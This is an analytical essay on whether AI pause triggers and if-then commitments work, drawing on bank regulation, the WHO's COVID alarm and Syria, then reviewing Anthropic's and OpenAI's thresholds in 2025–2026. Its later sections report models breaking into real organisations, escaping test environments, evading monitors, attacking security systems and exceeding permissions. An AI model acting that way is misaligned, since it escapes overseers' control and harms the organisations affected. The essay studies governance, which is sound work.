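One remedy is for developers to pause for only two weeks at first, while somebody runs a second test, and to pause for longer only if that test is also positive. If the second test is as accurate as the first and its errors are independent of the first test's, about 62% of the models that fail both will be dangerous. Independence matters because two tests that a model can fool with the same trick are not much better than one.

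False alarms can also weaken a trigger by changing what people expect of one another. If three companies pause for a false alarm and a fourth keeps going and wins their customers, all four will remember it at the next announcement. The next reading might be just as accurate, but each company would be less confident that the others would stop.

An early trigger runs this risk because it fires when many people see no danger. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a LessWrong post, lists conditions that somebody might have set in 2020 for a pause, such as an AI system appearing deceptive or pretending to share its makers' aims. The post argues that AI models have since met, or nearly met, all of these conditions, and that companies should therefore pause.

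Its author chose the list after seeing what had happened, so it can't show what people would have agreed to in 2020, only how such an agreement might have played out. Some would have called the early cases of deception the warning that everyone had promised to heed. Others would have replied that researchers in 2020 knew little about these systems and had overestimated how dangerous such behaviour would be. Karnofsky grants that today's if-then commitments might also look ill-conceived later.

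Setting the line later would avoid some of these arguments but leave less time to act. *There Is a Solution to AI's Existential Risk Problem*, another version of the conditional treaty proposal, drew the objection that it amounts to racing to the brink and hoping to be able to stop. Barrett and Dannenberg observe a similar problem with climate change, where early warnings of a tipping point may arrive so late that few options remain, even if they persuade countries to act.

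Karnofsky's answer is a buffer, so that the response begins when tests suggest a capability is fairly near. Suppose a time horizon of 64 hours would be dangerous and time horizons double every four months. A trigger set at 32 hours would give four months' warning, and one set at 8 hours would give a year. If a treaty takes a year to put into effect, the signatories need the 8-hour trigger, although many of them will not think a model that can do a day's work is dangerous.

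This calculation assumes steady progress, but capability can jump from one model release to the next. If the best model is at 7 hours and its successor is at 40, the line at 8 hours gives no more warning than the line at 32, because the same model crosses both. To get the year they counted on, the parties would have to start the response before training a model they expected to cross the line. They would then be pausing because of a forecast, which is easier to dispute than a test result.

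## Why a trigger may fire and be ignored

Even if a trigger fires early and nobody disputes the reading, the parties may carry on as before. According to premise 4 of the no-fire-alarm argument, people act on a trigger only if its firing creates common knowledge that action is due. Governments have set many triggers outside AI, and their responses when these fired give reasons to doubt both that common knowledge is always necessary, as the premise claims, and that it is sufficient.

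### The law of continued failure

Under Yudkowsky's law of continued failure, institutions that ignored earlier evidence will probably mishandle the next sign too. He imagines a country that protects every bank account with a nine-digit number, and he doesn't expect it to adopt something better even after thieves steal a hundred million of these numbers. He makes an exception for institutions that already get all but one or two steps right.

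NASA was such an exception, according to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares in their online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, engineers traced the probable cause to a worn wire near a leaky cooling line. NASA later sent seven missions to land on the Moon, and six of them did. Yudkowsky and Soares think AI companies are much further from competence, because when a model misbehaves they retrain it without finding out what went wrong inside it.

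The law is reasonable as a rule of inference. Suppose a government is equally likely to be competent or incompetent, and that a competent one responds well to 90% of clear warnings and an incompetent one to 10%. The chance that it will respond well to the first warning is 50%. If it ignores that warning, the chance that it is competent falls to 10%, and the chance that it will respond well to the next warning falls to 18%. But this assumes that both warnings test the same abilities and that nobody reforms the government in between.

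Soares used COVID-19 as a test in *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* (2022). In early 2021 he had urged people worried about AI to practise by getting governments to ban gain-of-function research, which can make viruses deadlier or more contagious. Few scientists do this work, governments provide much of their funding, and no large industry depends on it. The pandemic had just killed millions of people, and even a small chance that a laboratory had caused it seemed reason enough for a ban. Soares concluded that if governments couldn't ban this research, they would not be able to handle AI, where the commercial pressure to continue is enormous.

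Governments have done slightly better since then. President Trump restricted such research by executive order in May 2025. The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson complains in *Caring, the problem within* that this took 13 years, and Europe, Canada, Japan and Australia had not followed.

Readers of Soares's post objected that COVID-19 is a single example and that governments can be good at one thing and hopeless at another. They pointed to the bans on CFCs and chemical weapons and to the slow spread of nuclear weapons. One reader recalled a finding by the researcher Anders Sandberg that things are easy to ban when nobody really wants them. This explains the nuclear case less well, since many states would have liked to have the bomb. But the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to stop other countries from getting it and had the power to pressure them. This suggests that the interests of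 powerful states matter at least as much as their general competence, which is not reassuring about AI, because the most powerful states want it for themselves.

### Promises that stop being worth keeping

A competent party may also ignore a trigger, because the best plan to announce may not be the best plan to carry out. The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed this in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977).

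One of their examples concerns a flood plain where nobody ought to build. The government announces that it will never pay for dams there, so that people stay away. But once people have built houses, the government's best choice is to protect them. Builders expect this, so they ignore the announcement and build, and the government puts up the dams.

A promise to pause has the same weakness. Suppose an AI company gets lighter supervision, worth $2 billion, for promising to pause if a trigger fires. The company knows the trigger has a 10% chance of firing, and a pause would cost it $10 billion, net of any benefit to its own safety. The promise costs $1 billion on average, so it is worth making. But if the trigger fires, the company has already received the $2 billion benefit, and keeping the promise would cost the full $10 billion. It does better to break the promise unless doing so would cost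 more than $10 billion.

The sceptical director in the earlier example signed because she never expected to have to pause. This company forecast correctly and still wants to break its promise. Its rivals can predict this on the day it signs, so the promise gives them little reason to expect a pause.

A penalty for breaking the promise gives the company a reason to pause, but also a reason to dispute the test result. If pausing would cost $10 billion and openly breaking the promise would cost $12 billion in fines and lost customers, the company would rather pause. But if it claims the test was faulty, and there is an even chance that the courts and customers will accept this excuse, carrying on costs only $6 billion on average, so the company disputes the test and doesn't pause. The penalty would have to exceed $20 billion to make pausing cheaper.

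Kydland and Prescott recommended rules that are hard to change quickly. They suggested that Congress could set rules for economic policy that take effect only after two years. A similar delay for any change to a pause threshold would stop developers from lobbying to move the threshold just as they approached it. It would also keep a badly chosen threshold in place for two years.

### Whether backing down is expensive

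The political scientist James Fearon gave the main reason to expect people to keep promises that have become inconvenient. In *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994), he argued that a leader who makes a public threat and then backs down loses standing at home, a loss political scientists call an *audience cost*. The threat is more believable because the leader has this reason not to back down. Fearon suggested that democratic leaders can make more credible threats because voters can punish them.

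In survey experiments, Michael Tomz (2007) asked Americans to judge an imaginary president who stayed out while one country invaded another. Disapproval was about 16 percentage points higher when the president had first threatened to intervene.

Historical studies have been less encouraging. Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard (2011) argued that leaders usually keep their threats vague enough to leave a way out, and that the public cares more about whether a policy is good than whether it is consistent. Marc Trachtenberg (2012) examined about a dozen crises between great powers and found little evidence that audience costs decided any of them. But leaders who would be punished severely for backing down have good reason either to avoid making a threat or to carry it out, so historians would see few of them punished even if Fearon were right.

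In another experiment, Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz (2012) found that the public punished a president less for backing down if he said that new information had changed his mind. AI companies often learn new things about their models, so they could usually give the same excuse. A pause agreement could limit such excuses by listing the kinds of evidence that would excuse a party from pausing.

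### The WHO's alarm over COVID-19

On 30 January 2020 the World Health Organization (WHO) declared COVID-19 a public health emergency of international concern, the highest level of alarm its rules then allowed. Outside China there were 98 known cases in 18 countries and no deaths. The declaration was world news, so every government knew about it and knew that the others did.

Most governments did little for weeks. Italy locked down the whole country on 9 March, France on 17 March and Britain on 23 March. These dates alone would be an unfair measure, because in January the WHO had asked countries to be ready to find and isolate cases and trace their contacts, not to lock down. But many countries weren't ready to do that in March either. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which reviewed the response in 2021, called February 2020 a lost month, in which too many countries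 chose to wait and see.

The declaration left each government to decide what to do and when. The WHO could not penalise countries for ignoring its advice, and many governments also restricted travel when it advised them not to. Strict measures would have immediately lost governments money and popularity, to prevent deaths that might never come. This was also the WHO's sixth such declaration. The first was for swine flu in 2009, which turned out milder than many had feared, and critics had accused the WHO of exaggerating.

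Taiwan, which is not a member of the WHO, began checking passengers on flights from Wuhan on 31 December, a month before the declaration. As an island, it could protect itself by acting alone, so it needed neither a trigger nor common knowledge. A country that paused AI alone would still be exposed to AI built elsewhere.

South Korea's response to COVID-19 counts against the law of continued failure. In 2015 the country badly mishandled an outbreak of MERS, a related disease, and 38 people died. It then changed its laws so that officials could approve new tests quickly in an emergency, and it approved its first COVID-19 test on 4 February 2020. Because of this reform, its failure in 2015 would have been a poor guide to its response in 2020.

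### The red line in Syria

In August 2012 President Obama said that a "red line" for the United States would be seeing "a whole bunch of chemical weapons moving around or being utilized" in Syria's civil war. He said this would "change my calculus", but did not specify how many weapons would cross the line or what he would do in response.

The vagueness began to matter in June 2013, when the White House concluded that the Syrian government had used chemical weapons several times on a small scale, killing 100 to 150 people. Obama responded by promising the rebels more military support. On 21 August, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin hit suburbs of Damascus. The US government counted 1,429 deaths, though other estimates were much lower. Russia blamed the rebels, but few people in Washington doubted that Syria had crossed the line.

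Obama prepared to launch missiles, but the British parliament voted against taking part, and on 31 August he announced that he would first ask Congress for approval. In a Pew poll that week, 48% of Americans opposed air strikes and 29% favoured them. Congress looked likely to refuse. On 4 September Obama said, "I didn't set a red line. The world set a red line." Russia then proposed that Syria give up its chemical weapons. The United States called off the strike, and by the following June Syria had handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals.

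Obama did not carry out the strike most people thought he had threatened, but he may have achieved more than a few days of bombing would have. The prospect of a strike probably helped bring about the deal. The deal was only a partial success, since Syrian forces used sarin again in 2017.

Audience costs put little pressure on Obama to strike Syria, because much of his audience didn't want a strike. Pew found afterwards that 67% of Americans approved of his decision to delay the strikes and try diplomacy. A public promise is therefore most likely to bind a leader if the public still wants the action when it is due. Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, but they might not support a pause if it meant losing their jobs or savings.

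### Banks that ran short of capital

American bank regulation is the clearest test, because the trigger is a numerical threshold that hundreds of banks have crossed, and the law sets out the response. Government auditors have also checked what happened each time.

A bank's capital is roughly what would be left for its owners if it paid all its debts. When a bank without enough capital fails, a federal insurance fund has to cover insured depositors' losses. *Bank Supervision* (1991), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined 72 banks that were struggling to meet capital standards. About half failed to increase their capital or correct the underlying problems. Regulators had wide discretion and preferred to work informally with the banks. GAO thought regulators could and should have taken stronger action in 37 cases, and recommended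 a "tripwire system" that would require them to act.

Congress passed such a law the same year and called it *prompt corrective action*. If a bank's total capital falls below 8% of its assets, weighted by how risky they are, it must stop paying dividends, limit its growth and submit a plan to rebuild its capital. The restrictions tighten as capital falls further. Once a stricter measure of capital drops to 2% of total assets, regulators must generally close the bank within 90 days. The first restrictions take effect automatically, so they don't depend on an official being willing to impose them.

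Regulators obeyed the law in its first serious test, the financial crisis that began in 2007. Between January 2006 and March 2010, 117 banks fell to the lowest level. Regulators closed 105 of them within 90 days and the other 12 within 129 days, as the law allowed, according to *Evaluation of Prompt Regulatory Action Implementation* (2011), by the inspectors general of the FDIC, Treasury and Federal Reserve. In the 1980s, regulators had often given failing banks years to grow out of their problems. Regulators told the inspectors that the rule gave them a "bright line" that state officials and bankers could easily understand.

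Obeying the law did little to save banks or protect the insurance fund. According to GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011), 569 banks fell below the capital thresholds between January 2006 and September 2010, and 270 of them failed, all at a loss to the fund. Only 30 were open and clearly out of trouble at the end of the period. Another 25 banks failed without crossing any threshold. The median loss was 27.7% of assets for failed banks that had crossed a threshold and 29.1% for those that had not. After accounting for the banks' financial condition, GAO estimated that the law reduced losses by one to three percentage points, but the difference could easily have been due to chance.

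These figures may understate how useful the law was. Officials told GAO that banks often hold extra capital to stay clear of the thresholds. Banks that survived for this reason are not among the 569. A pause trigger might similarly help before it fires, if it makes developers improve their protections early.

The main problem was that capital falls late, because a bank can make bad loans for years before it records the losses. By the start of 2008, bad loans amounted to 4.5% of assets at banks that later failed, compared with 1.3% at healthy ones, but most of the failures came in 2009 and 2010. Capital could also fall suddenly. The inspectors general found that 20 of the 108 failed banks they reviewed that had crossed a threshold had dropped straight from adequate capital or better to the lowest category. AI capabilities could jump past an early trigger in the same way.

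Banks also reported their own capital, and they tended to be optimistic. Among the banks with the worst safety rating that the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) supervised, half had to make substantial corrections to their financial reports, and these usually lowered their stated capital. Some bankers may simply have misjudged a collapsing market, but banks also had a reason to overstate their capital, because they would suffer if the trigger fired.

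Regulators had often noticed banks' problems early. GAO found that 82.5% of 252 failed banks had been on a watch list within two years of failing, typically for about 21 months. But of 60 banks that failed between January 2008 and June 2009, half had received no enforcement action until the last 180 days before failure. GAO had found much the same thing in 1991.

The law of continued failure therefore predicted the regulators' behaviour well where they had discretion, but badly where Congress had removed it. Twenty years after the first audit, they were still slow to act on early signs of trouble, but they closed banks on time when the statute required it.

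Congress originally wanted earlier triggers too. The 1991 law called for numerical standards for banks' loan quality and earnings, with compulsory action against banks that missed them. In 1994, before a crisis had tested these standards, Congress dropped the requirement out of concern for the burden on banks. Regulators issued flexible guidelines instead, which they rarely used. Opponents of a trigger can weaken it before it fires, and may find this easier in good times, when few people are paying attention.

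Critics can also cite a trigger's failure as an argument against it. American Banker's *GAO becomes bank ally in claiming regulators too focused on capital levels* reported that bankers had found support in the 2011 GAO audit for their complaint that regulators cared too much about capital. But GAO had recommended that regulators consider adding more triggers that would require them to act sooner.

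### What separated the three cases

| | WHO emergency | Red line in Syria | Bank capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response set in advance | General advice to prepare | None stated | Restrictions, then closure |
| Duty to act | None the WHO could enforce | None | Set by law |
| Who mainly paid for acting | The government that acted | The government that acted | The bank's owners |
| How late the trigger fired | Early for most countries | After many deaths | Usually too late to save the bank |
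| What followed | Many governments waited for weeks | A deal in place of a strike | Regulators acted on time |

Regulators acted on the bank trigger even though it came late, while many governments ignored the WHO's early alarm. Timing therefore can't explain who acted, though it helps explain how much good their action did. The legal duty and the prescribed response probably explain more. But three such different cases can't prove this, and closing a small bank is much easier than bombing Syria or shutting down an economy.

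A trigger may also be ignored because acting on it would hurt whoever has to decide. Regulators didn't lose their own money when they closed a bank, but governments that imposed lockdowns damaged their own economies. A company that promised to pause itself would also be hurt by acting, so it would be safer to give the decision to an agency that doesn't profit from continued development. Even then, a government might be reluctant to stop an AI company that much of the economy relied on. Officials and an industry group told GAO that large banks short of capital were more likely than small ones to get financial help or extra time, and during the financial crisis regulators used emergency powers to support some large banks because they feared for the whole system.

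Premise 4 is too strong. Regulators could close a bank even if bankers didn't all believe it was in danger, because one authority had the power and the duty to act, though it helped that everyone understood the rule. The United States and China have no such authority over them, so each still needs good reason to expect the other to comply, and premise 4 is closer to the truth. But the WHO's declaration was about as public as an announcement can be, and that wasn't enough.

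### Halting without a trigger

Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that governments should halt frontier AI development now. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, they argue that a clear warning may never come, because an AI capable of killing everyone would not make a clumsy attempt first. A lesser disaster would probably involve a weaker system, and companies could treat it as a reason to speed up. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, for example, companies might say they had to hurry to build AI that could defend against pandemics.

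They also think a shock mainly helps people who already know what they want. After 11 September 2001, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks, because some officials already wanted to and saw their chance. Politicians might likewise use a small AI disaster to ban superintelligence, but only if they had prepared beforehand.

An immediate halt has an advantage over a trigger, because nobody has to take a measurement or argue about what it means. Geoffrey Irving wants a pause now for a related reason: he expects the main technical disputes to outlast the time available. But a halt also has to be maintained, and every month would give companies and governments a new reason to resume. It would therefore need much the same inspectors and penalties as a trigger.

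A halt is also harder to get than an if-then commitment, since even Dario Amodei rejects a halt. People who disagree about the danger can still sign an if-then commitment, so it may be the only kind of agreement available.

The choice between seeking a halt now and agreeing on a trigger depends partly on how likely the trigger is to fire early enough. Suppose, using invented numbers, that governments have a 3% chance of agreeing to halt now and a 60% chance of keeping to it, which gives a 1.8% chance of success. Suppose also that they have a 30% chance of signing a conditional agreement, that its trigger has a 50% chance of firing early enough, and that they then have a 40% chance of obeying it. The conditional agreement has a 6% chance of success, so it looks better. But if the trigger has only a 10% chance of firing early enough, the agreement's chance of success falls to 1.2%, and the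 halt looks better. The experience with bank capital makes the 10% figure hard to dismiss.

Campaigners could ask for a halt and accept a trigger if governments refuse. Yudkowsky's worry about the word "later" applies here, because governments that have signed a conditional agreement may feel they have dealt with the problem. One safeguard would be to make them do the difficult work when they sign: pay for the inspectors, give an agency the power to stop a training run, and pass the penalties into law. A halt would also require most of that work, and a government that refused to do it would show early that it was unlikely to act when the trigger fired.

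## What AI developers did when their thresholds were reached

AI companies have also set their own thresholds for action, and by December 2026 two of them, Anthropic and OpenAI, had acted on theirs. Both mostly added safeguards and carried on. They also paused some work, but usually after an AI system had broken into something or escaped its test environment. OpenAI's only general pause lasted 11 days.

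### What 16 companies promised in Seoul

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had signed voluntary promises about their most advanced models. The signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu. Under the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company would set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable unless reduced. If a company could not keep the risks below its thresholds, it promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

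That is a pause trigger, and it makes no exception for a company whose rivals don't pause. But each company would choose its own thresholds and decide whether its protections were good enough. The signatories also said that they might change their approaches to these promises, as long as they explained the changes publicly. So they agreed that each company would have a rule, but they didn't agree on a common rule or choose anyone to announce that a model had crossed a threshold.

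In the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, 27 countries committed to developing shared thresholds, including for models that could help someone build biological or chemical weapons. But the thresholds that companies reached in 2025 and 2026 were still ones they had written themselves.

### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, before the Seoul summit. The policy grouped protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) based on what a model could do. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level.

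ASL-3 protections make it harder to use a model for catastrophic harm and harder to steal its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anthropic concluded that Claude Sonnet 3.7, released in February 2025, did not need these protections, but expected that a later model might. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how the company began preparing them in advance.

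In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections, although it was not certain the model required them. *Activating ASL-3 protections* explains that the company's policy allowed it to take this precaution. One worry was biological weapons. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said the company's modelling suggested that someone might be able to use the model to try to make something like COVID.

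Here the threshold worked much as Anthropic intended. The company prepared early and put the burden of proof on showing that the model was safe, so it did not have to wait for a test to settle what the model could do. But the protections were ready in time for the release, so Anthropic did not have to choose between following its policy and releasing the model on time.

Anthropic did less well on a related promise, made in 2023, to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that Anthropic's policy, as updated on 14 May 2025, had no public definition of ASL-4. Anthropic said it had ruled out the need for ASL-4 protections for Opus 4, but outsiders did not know what those protections would be.

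### The pledge Anthropic dropped

In its original policy, Anthropic promised to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its models advanced faster than its ability to follow its own safety procedures (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with a version without this pledge.

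Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) relies on a published safety roadmap, regular risk reports and outside reviews. Under the policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

Anthropic blamed "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". A board member preferred flexible responses to "tying [ourselves] to the mast". But Odysseus had himself tied to the mast because he knew he would want to change course once he heard the Sirens.

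Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its word, and some now regard every such promise by an AI company as worthless. Calling them all worthless seems too strong, since Anthropic had applied ASL-3 when it thought it might have to. Openly withdrawing a promise one no longer intends to keep also has some merit, because rivals and governments might otherwise rely on it.

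As far as the public knows, Anthropic never paused under the pledge before dropping it. Congress likewise abandoned its early triggers for banks before a crisis tested them. Anthropic also kept changing the new policy and lists three further versions by 26 May. Even if each change was an improvement, a rival deciding whether to rely on the policy would have had to read four versions in about three months.

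Anthropic's new policy is harder to reconcile with its Seoul promise not to develop a model whose risks it could not keep below its thresholds, whatever its competitors did. But the signatories had allowed for changes of approach, and Anthropic gave its reasons publicly, so it could plausibly claim to be following the Seoul text even after dropping the promise.

### OpenAI's rule for "Critical" models

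OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of dangerous capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model can reach a "High" or "Critical" level in each. Models that reach High need adequate safeguards before release, and those that reach Critical also need them during development.

A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can do either of two things without detailed human direction:

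- find and exploit previously unknown flaws, of every severity, in many well-defended critical systems
- devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when someone gives it only a broad goal

OpenAI undertook to "halt further development" at this level until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

OpenAI's plan to halt development is less definite than it sounds, because OpenAI would write the standard for ending the halt and could shorten the halt by writing it quickly. It also did not specify whether "development" meant only the model that had crossed the threshold or its successors too. An internal group would advise on safeguards, OpenAI's leadership would decide, and a committee of the board would oversee the decision.

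OpenAI also reserved the right to lower its own requirements if another developer released an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It would have to admit the change publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more cautious than the other developer.

OpenAI expected to update its Preparedness Framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a LessWrong post criticizing the rewrite, noted that the company had not yet worked out how to respond to such a model.

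### The Astra decision

OpenAI had to respond in August 2026, when its staff tested GPT-6 Astra.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out Critical capability, and paused Astra work that fell short of new security requirements |
| 18 August | Reported a two-week pause in some training of its latest models, and kept its largest planned run on hold |
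| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
| 1 September | Declared that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were sufficient for release |
| 3 September | Released Astra, with limited access to its strongest cyber capabilities |

OpenAI published *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) the day after it reached the preliminary conclusion that it might have crossed its threshold. It announced this before it had finished measuring, as a good trigger agreement would require.

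Further tests removed most of the doubt, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) presents them as evidence that Astra had crossed the threshold. The model scored 100% on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but it might have seen some of the answers in training. OpenAI therefore built another test from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In a separate expert-led assessment, it broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the computer underneath.

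Whether OpenAI followed its own rule depends on how one reads "halt". On 7 August, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, but it had not confirmed this. By the time it did, on 1 September, it considered its safeguards sufficient. On one reading, Astra was never both confirmed as Critical and without adequate safeguards, so OpenAI never had to halt its development.

A stricter reader would say that a model that might be Critical should count as Critical until tests show otherwise, and that OpenAI should therefore have stopped developing Astra on 7 August. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), some training and testing of Astra met the new requirements and continued, while a significant number of other tasks remained paused.

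Another difficulty is that the standard for ending a halt depended on a framework that OpenAI had yet to update. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), most of the framework dated back to 2023, and OpenAI was still rewriting it on 18 August. OpenAI seems not to have published the new version by December. It had said it would update the framework before a model became Critical, but it did not, although it did describe many of its safeguards for Astra.

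The safeguards were real, however. OpenAI isolated its research systems from one another and from the internet, encrypted copies of Astra, and had automated monitors examine the model's actions and written reasoning. It estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models. It also reported "great cost and delays" to its research.

OpenAI's case for releasing Astra rested partly on comparisons with GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests where people or other models tried to trick the two models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol refused 59%. OpenAI also gave both models very hard hacking tasks and an opportunity to attack the surrounding security systems instead. Sol tried to attack them in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did.

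Even if Astra was safer than Sol, it was not necessarily safe enough. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges that Astra was better than Sol at controlling the written reasoning that monitors examine, and that it could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when testers told it to. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a warning that an absence of observed failures does not show that a model is reliable in every setting. OpenAI, which wanted to release Astra, made the final decision on both whether the model was Critical and whether its safeguards were sufficient. The evidence that it was Critical was strong, but the evidence that its safeguards were sufficient was more open to dispute.

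OpenAI limited what most customers could do with Astra. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards could also interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity. At first, only a small group of testers could use the advanced cyber capabilities, and OpenAI planned to give access to more people working on defence.

Two months later, on 5 November, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model built for finding and exploiting security flaws and also rated Critical, to a small group of vetted customers. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI's researchers had used it to help develop attacks on 948 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, 588 of them previously unknown. The company disclosed its critical findings to the Linux maintainers and planned to give more approved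 customers access to the model within weeks. In practice, the Critical level now leads to a restricted release rather than a lasting halt.

### Pauses after incidents

In August, OpenAI reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores, on its latest models meant for release. The pause is hard to attribute to the Astra threshold alone. On 18 August the company gave both the Hugging Face intrusion and the Astra results as reasons for slowing down. In September it linked the pause more directly to the intrusion and said it had used the time to make its training systems more secure.

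OpenAI's first response to the intrusion had been quicker. It immediately stopped running its leading models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. It then restarted tasks one at a time as it found safe ways to run them.

The September pause was broader. On the 20th, a research model in training used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models, then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents escaped in ways nobody had anticipated, exploiting unknown flaws in outside software and mistakes in OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI fixed the problems they found and resumed training on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

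OpenAI's framework did not clearly require this pause, which the incident seems to have prompted. If OpenAI finds evidence that its safeguards aren't working as expected, the framework requires it to check the evidence and review whether the safeguards are sufficient. One could still argue that a Critical model without working safeguards must stop.

Outsiders still had to trust OpenAI's account of much of the repair work. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had found a way for agents to take hundreds of actions without being monitored. OpenAI told the two groups it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

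OpenAI has since made stopping easier. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes a control system that can stop research models from producing output within 35 seconds of an order. Such a system would help a company comply with a pause, but someone would still have to give the order.

OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within its permissions, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). In *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI later presented the decision as part of meeting its safety standards. The framework might have required OpenAI to hold the model back, since one way to show that a dangerous model is safe to release is to show that it follows instructions. But the reported problem was the model's behavior,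 not a new level of capability, and it is unclear whether any written threshold forced the decision.

Anthropic had similar trouble that summer. In July it disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests. It then stopped external cyber evaluations and paused some riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). By then it had dropped its general pledge to pause, and it is not known to have cited any other threshold that required these measures.

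### Responses and their causes

Anthropic's delay in training its next leading model belongs with these cases too.

| Case | Response | Main cause | Did a written threshold require it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Added safeguards | A threshold the model might have crossed | Not clearly; the policy allowed it as a precaution |
| GPT-6 Astra, August–September 2026 | Added safeguards, pause of some work, limited release | A written threshold | Safeguards, yes; a full halt, disputable |
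| OpenAI's training of models for release, summer 2026 | Pause of some work for two weeks | The Hugging Face intrusion, with the Astra results as a further reason | Not clearly |
| Anthropic's tests and training, summer 2026 | Pause of some work for several weeks | Incidents | None known |
| OpenAI's most capable models, September 2026 | General pause for 11 days | An incident | Not clearly; the framework called for a review |
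| GPT-6.1 Astra, autumn 2026 | Release withheld | Internal test results | Unclear |
| Anthropic's next leading model, November 2026 | Start of training delayed | No particular incident given | None known |

The broadest pause followed an incident, not a capability threshold. When a model crosses a threshold, its developer can usually argue that better safeguards make it safe to continue, but an escape shows the developer that its safeguards failed. An incident may also be easier to recover from, because engineers can fix the vulnerability the model used and then resume. A company that stopped because it didn't know how to control its next model would have no such obvious point at which to restart.

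None of these companies named outside pressure as its main reason for pausing. Such pressure may still have contributed, since Anthropic delayed its next model after months of public argument about slowing down. Outside pressure had the opposite effect in February, when Anthropic cited competition as a reason to drop its pledge.

OpenAI and Anthropic stopped valuable work without any known legal order to do so, which is evidence against the view that AI companies will ignore every inconvenient warning. But seven cases from two companies aren't enough to estimate how often developers respond well, especially since six of them came within a few months and several had related causes. The companies also reported most of the facts themselves. If another Seoul signatory crossed a threshold and kept quiet, its case would be missing from the table.

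### From one company's rule to a trigger for rivals

None of these cases tested an agreement under which several developers would stop at once. OpenAI paused in September, and no rival is known to have stopped with it. OpenAI didn't need common knowledge that action was due, because it could stop its own training without anyone else's agreement. The cases therefore show that one company can pause without that common knowledge, which is the condition in premise 4, but they don't show that rivals could pause together without it.

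They are also weak evidence of how a developer would treat a pause that put it far behind its rivals. Suppose a rival's models double their time horizon every four months. If a developer makes no progress for 11 days, the rival's time horizon grows by about 6%. Over three months, it grows by about 68%. A company might accept the shorter delay to repair its systems but refuse the longer one.

Anthropic's reason for dropping its pledge partly supports a common trigger. If it was unwilling to stop alone because competitors would continue, an agreement that stopped them too would remove that objection. The clause about rivals in OpenAI's framework suggests a similar concern. But nobody has yet tested whether either company would sign an agreement with real penalties, or whether it would find another objection when the trigger was reached.

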